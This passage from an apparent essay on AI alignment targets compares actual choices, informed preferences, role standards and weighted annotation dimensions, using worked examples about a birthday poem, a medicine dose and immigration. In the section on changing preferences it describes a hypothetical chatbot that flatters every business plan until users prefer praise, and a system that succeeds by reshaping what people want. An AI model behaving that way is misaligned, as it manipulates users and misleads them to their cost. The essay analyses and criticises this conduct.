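In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would choose the concept based on the job the AI system is meant to do. They call the judgments of a single quality that annotators usually supply *goodness-of-a-kind* judgments, like the judgment that something is a good knife. If the labels record these judgments, developers are using annotators' picks to teach a model an approximate version of a standard, and those who describe this as matching human preferences are misdescribing it.

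Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should choose that standard openly, to suit each system's role. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. For a general chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, helps with difficult decisions without taking them over, and refuses to help hurt other people. It may also put someone's deeper values ahead of an immediate request. It still has to learn what each user prefers, but that is separate from learning how to assist.

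The people affected by the system should agree on its standards. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but they leave out the stories' authors, who might reasonably claim a veto. Likewise, if most annotators don't notice a form of prejudice, a majority vote on what is harmful will miss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be better to give more weight to the people the harm would affect.

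One worry is that people won't agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can use standards people *would* agree to, that groups can run separate systems when this would do little harm to others, and that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing how to rank every outcome. The argument for separate systems is persuasive for a poetry assistant, but relying on hypothetical agreement is risky because the company would usually decide what everyone would have agreed to.

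*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives some idea of how much people disagree before any negotiation. It analyzes the principles that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an AI system as part of the PRISM survey. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People openly disagreed about safety restrictions and about how human an AI should seem. Many also separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction that a pick between two responses can't express. The answers were brief, and the researchers' coding of them was only moderately consistent. Because the answers came before any negotiation, they don't show that negotiation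 would fail, but they suggest that people who agree on a word such as "truthful" would still have to agree on what it means.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the preference data itself needs to change, because a ranking mixes values with the effects of addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of what her family will say. Economists try to filter out distorted preferences, but to do so they have to decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and they can't get that from the ranking. The paper proposes *thick models of value*, which would also represent why people care about something and how their values support one another. A thick label might read "B, because the user could lose her savings", and a developer could then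 check whether the reason applies to a new case. The paper concedes that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### When neither response is better

All five targets have a problem when there is no ranking to learn. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses this case to explain *incommensurable* options, where neither is better and they aren't equally good. Slightly improving one option tests for this. If the two were equally good, the improved one would now be better. But the student would probably be as torn as before if he learned that he could contribute a little more to the war.

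A reward model can't represent incommensurability, just as the Bradley–Terry model couldn't fit the child's choice between the bicycles and the pony. Suppose a publisher has rejected a writer's novel, and annotators split evenly between a candid reply to the writer and a consoling one. Someone then tidies up the candid reply, and 75% of annotators prefer the new version to the old. The model predicts that 75% will also prefer it to the consoling reply, but if the two replies are incommensurable, annotators may still split evenly.

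Scoring candor and kindness separately doesn't solve the problem. A developer can discard any reply that another beats on both scores, but the remaining list includes easy choices as well as hard ones. Wang's example of an easy choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where the cake stays on the list because it is better in one respect.

Role standards also fail to produce a ranking if the role calls for both candor and kindness. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when the user faces a hard choice, a good assistant lays out the considerations and leaves the decision to the user. A reward model can rank that reply above one that tells the student to enlist, even though nobody can rank enlisting against staying. This doesn't help when the replies themselves are incommensurable, as the candid and consoling ones may be.

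How much that matters depends on the stakes. Wang thinks it is fine to choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and the same is presumably true of two good jokes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade cost against quality. When more is at stake, a chatbot could offer both replies or ask which the user wants. A minority of philosophers think that hard choices do have an answer and we just know too little to see it. If they are right, more information would eventually produce a ranking, but developers don't have that information now.

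### When using the system changes what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that developers are targeting preferences that change, and are helping to change them. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through goals and commitments to lasting values, all of which can change. Even choosing changes preferences, because people tend to value an option more after they choose it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with.

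Suppose a chatbot praises every business plan for a year. Users get used to the praise, and ordinary objections start to feel insulting. In the next round of comparisons, they choose praise more often. The developer's reward model now predicts their choices more accurately, which counts as progress if the developer judges the project by predictive accuracy.

Using informed preferences accounts for some of these changes. If someone stops wanting praise because it cost her money, she has learned something, and her later preference is the better guide. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences also change without their learning anything, through drift or adaptation to bad circumstances, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. A system that aims to satisfy whatever people currently prefer may even succeed by changing their preferences to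 ones that are easier to satisfy.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that the changes are ones people endorse on reflection, rest on good evidence and don't come from manipulation. Endorsement isn't enough by itself, because a year of praise may also change what a user endorses. The other two conditions are closer to standards of conduct for an assistant, so this objection counts more against targets based on what people want or enjoy than against role standards. It has little force on matters of fact, since the safe dose of a drug, for example, stays the same however many people come to prefer a reassuring answer.

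### A poem, a medicine and a policy

Consider three requests, each with two replies:

- A user wants a poem for his brother's fortieth birthday. One poem teases the brother about his age, and the other is tender.
- A user asks whether she can take two cold remedies together. Both contain paracetamol. One reply cheerfully says yes, and the other warns that together they could exceed the safe dose.
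- A user who wants less immigration asks whether his country should admit more people. One reply argues that it shouldn't, and the other gives the best case for each side.

| Target | Birthday poem | Cold remedies | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | Whichever the user picks | The cheerful reply, if she doesn't know what the remedies contain | Probably the one-sided reply |
| Informed preferences | The same, unless the brother hates jokes about his age | The warning | Unclear, since more facts may not settle it |
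| Experienced satisfaction | Whichever gives more pleasure | The cheerful reply at first, the warning if harm would follow | Probably the one-sided reply |
| Considered judgments | Whichever the annotator thinks is the better poem | The warning, if the annotator can check | Annotators may divide |
| Role standards | The tone the user asked for, or either | The warning | Both sides, if those affected have agreed on that |

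The choice of target hardly matters for the poem. Different targets would often lead to the same poem, though for different reasons, and a user who dislikes it can ask for another.

In the cold remedy example, the warning is the better reply under nearly every target once people know what is in the packets. Sugden's approach needn't be an exception, because a user who picks the cheerful reply makes the same kind of mistake as Norma did with her boxes. The danger is training on picks from people who don't know the ingredients, or on ratings collected before anything has gone wrong.

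The choice of target changes the answer most on the immigration question. Suppose 60% of annotators want less immigration, 40% want more, and all of them pick the one-sided reply that agrees with them. The reply favoring less immigration then scores about 0.4 higher. If the two replies were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the exact solution described earlier makes that reply about 58 times as likely as the opposing one. The chatbot would then argue the majority's case to nearly everyone. If it learned each user's picks separately, it would tell people on both sides that they were right.

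A role standard could avoid both results, but what it requires depends on the role. A general assistant might need to present both sides, while a program that helps students prepare for debates should argue whichever side they ask for. People who agree that an answer should be balanced may still disagree about which views it should include. But they can debate that in public before training starts, which they can't do if nobody knows that most of the annotators favor one side.

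### One target for each quality

If different tasks call for different targets, a developer could use several instead of looking for one. Coyne's proposal, described earlier, splits annotation into dimensions and gives annotators a different role in each. The role depends on whether the right answer is determined by a fact, a community's attitudes or, where reasonable people continue to disagree, a decision that somebody has to make. Coyne would leave style largely to the company because how its chatbot talks affects its reputation.

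The same approach works with the targets discussed here. Users' own choices can set the tone of a poem, facts can correct judgments of a dose, and agreed standards can govern political answers. Even "helpfulness" may need splitting, since it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Coyne cites experiments in which labels for separate aspects worked better than a single overall label. But each added pipeline takes more computing power, and Coyne expects the drawbacks of adding more to outweigh the benefits at some point.

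The more serious drawback is that someone must combine the dimensions, as with the separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the warning about the cold remedies beats the cheerful reply by 2 points on accuracy and loses by 5 on warmth. The warning wins only if accuracy counts more than two and a half times as much as warmth, and a developer who used that weight everywhere might get birthday poems that state the brother's age correctly but lack warmth. Developers can't get the right weights from the labels, because picks alone don't show how much an improvement is worth, as the impossibility theorem described earlier implies.

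The developer could vary the weights with the context, or let users choose a mode. She could also rule out some trade-offs entirely, so that warmth can't make up for a dangerous dose. Someone must still decide which requests count as medical, and a request for a funny poem about mixing cold remedies is hard to classify. The dimensions also aren't fully separate, since a frightened patient may stop reading an accurate warning that is too blunt.

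Coyne replies that any single overall score already contains weights, so the problem isn't unique to this proposal. That is right, and it is a reason to split the score. When annotators give one overall pick, each applies her own weights, and the dataset doesn't record them. If a developer states that accuracy counts three times as much as warmth, critics can at least dispute that weighting.
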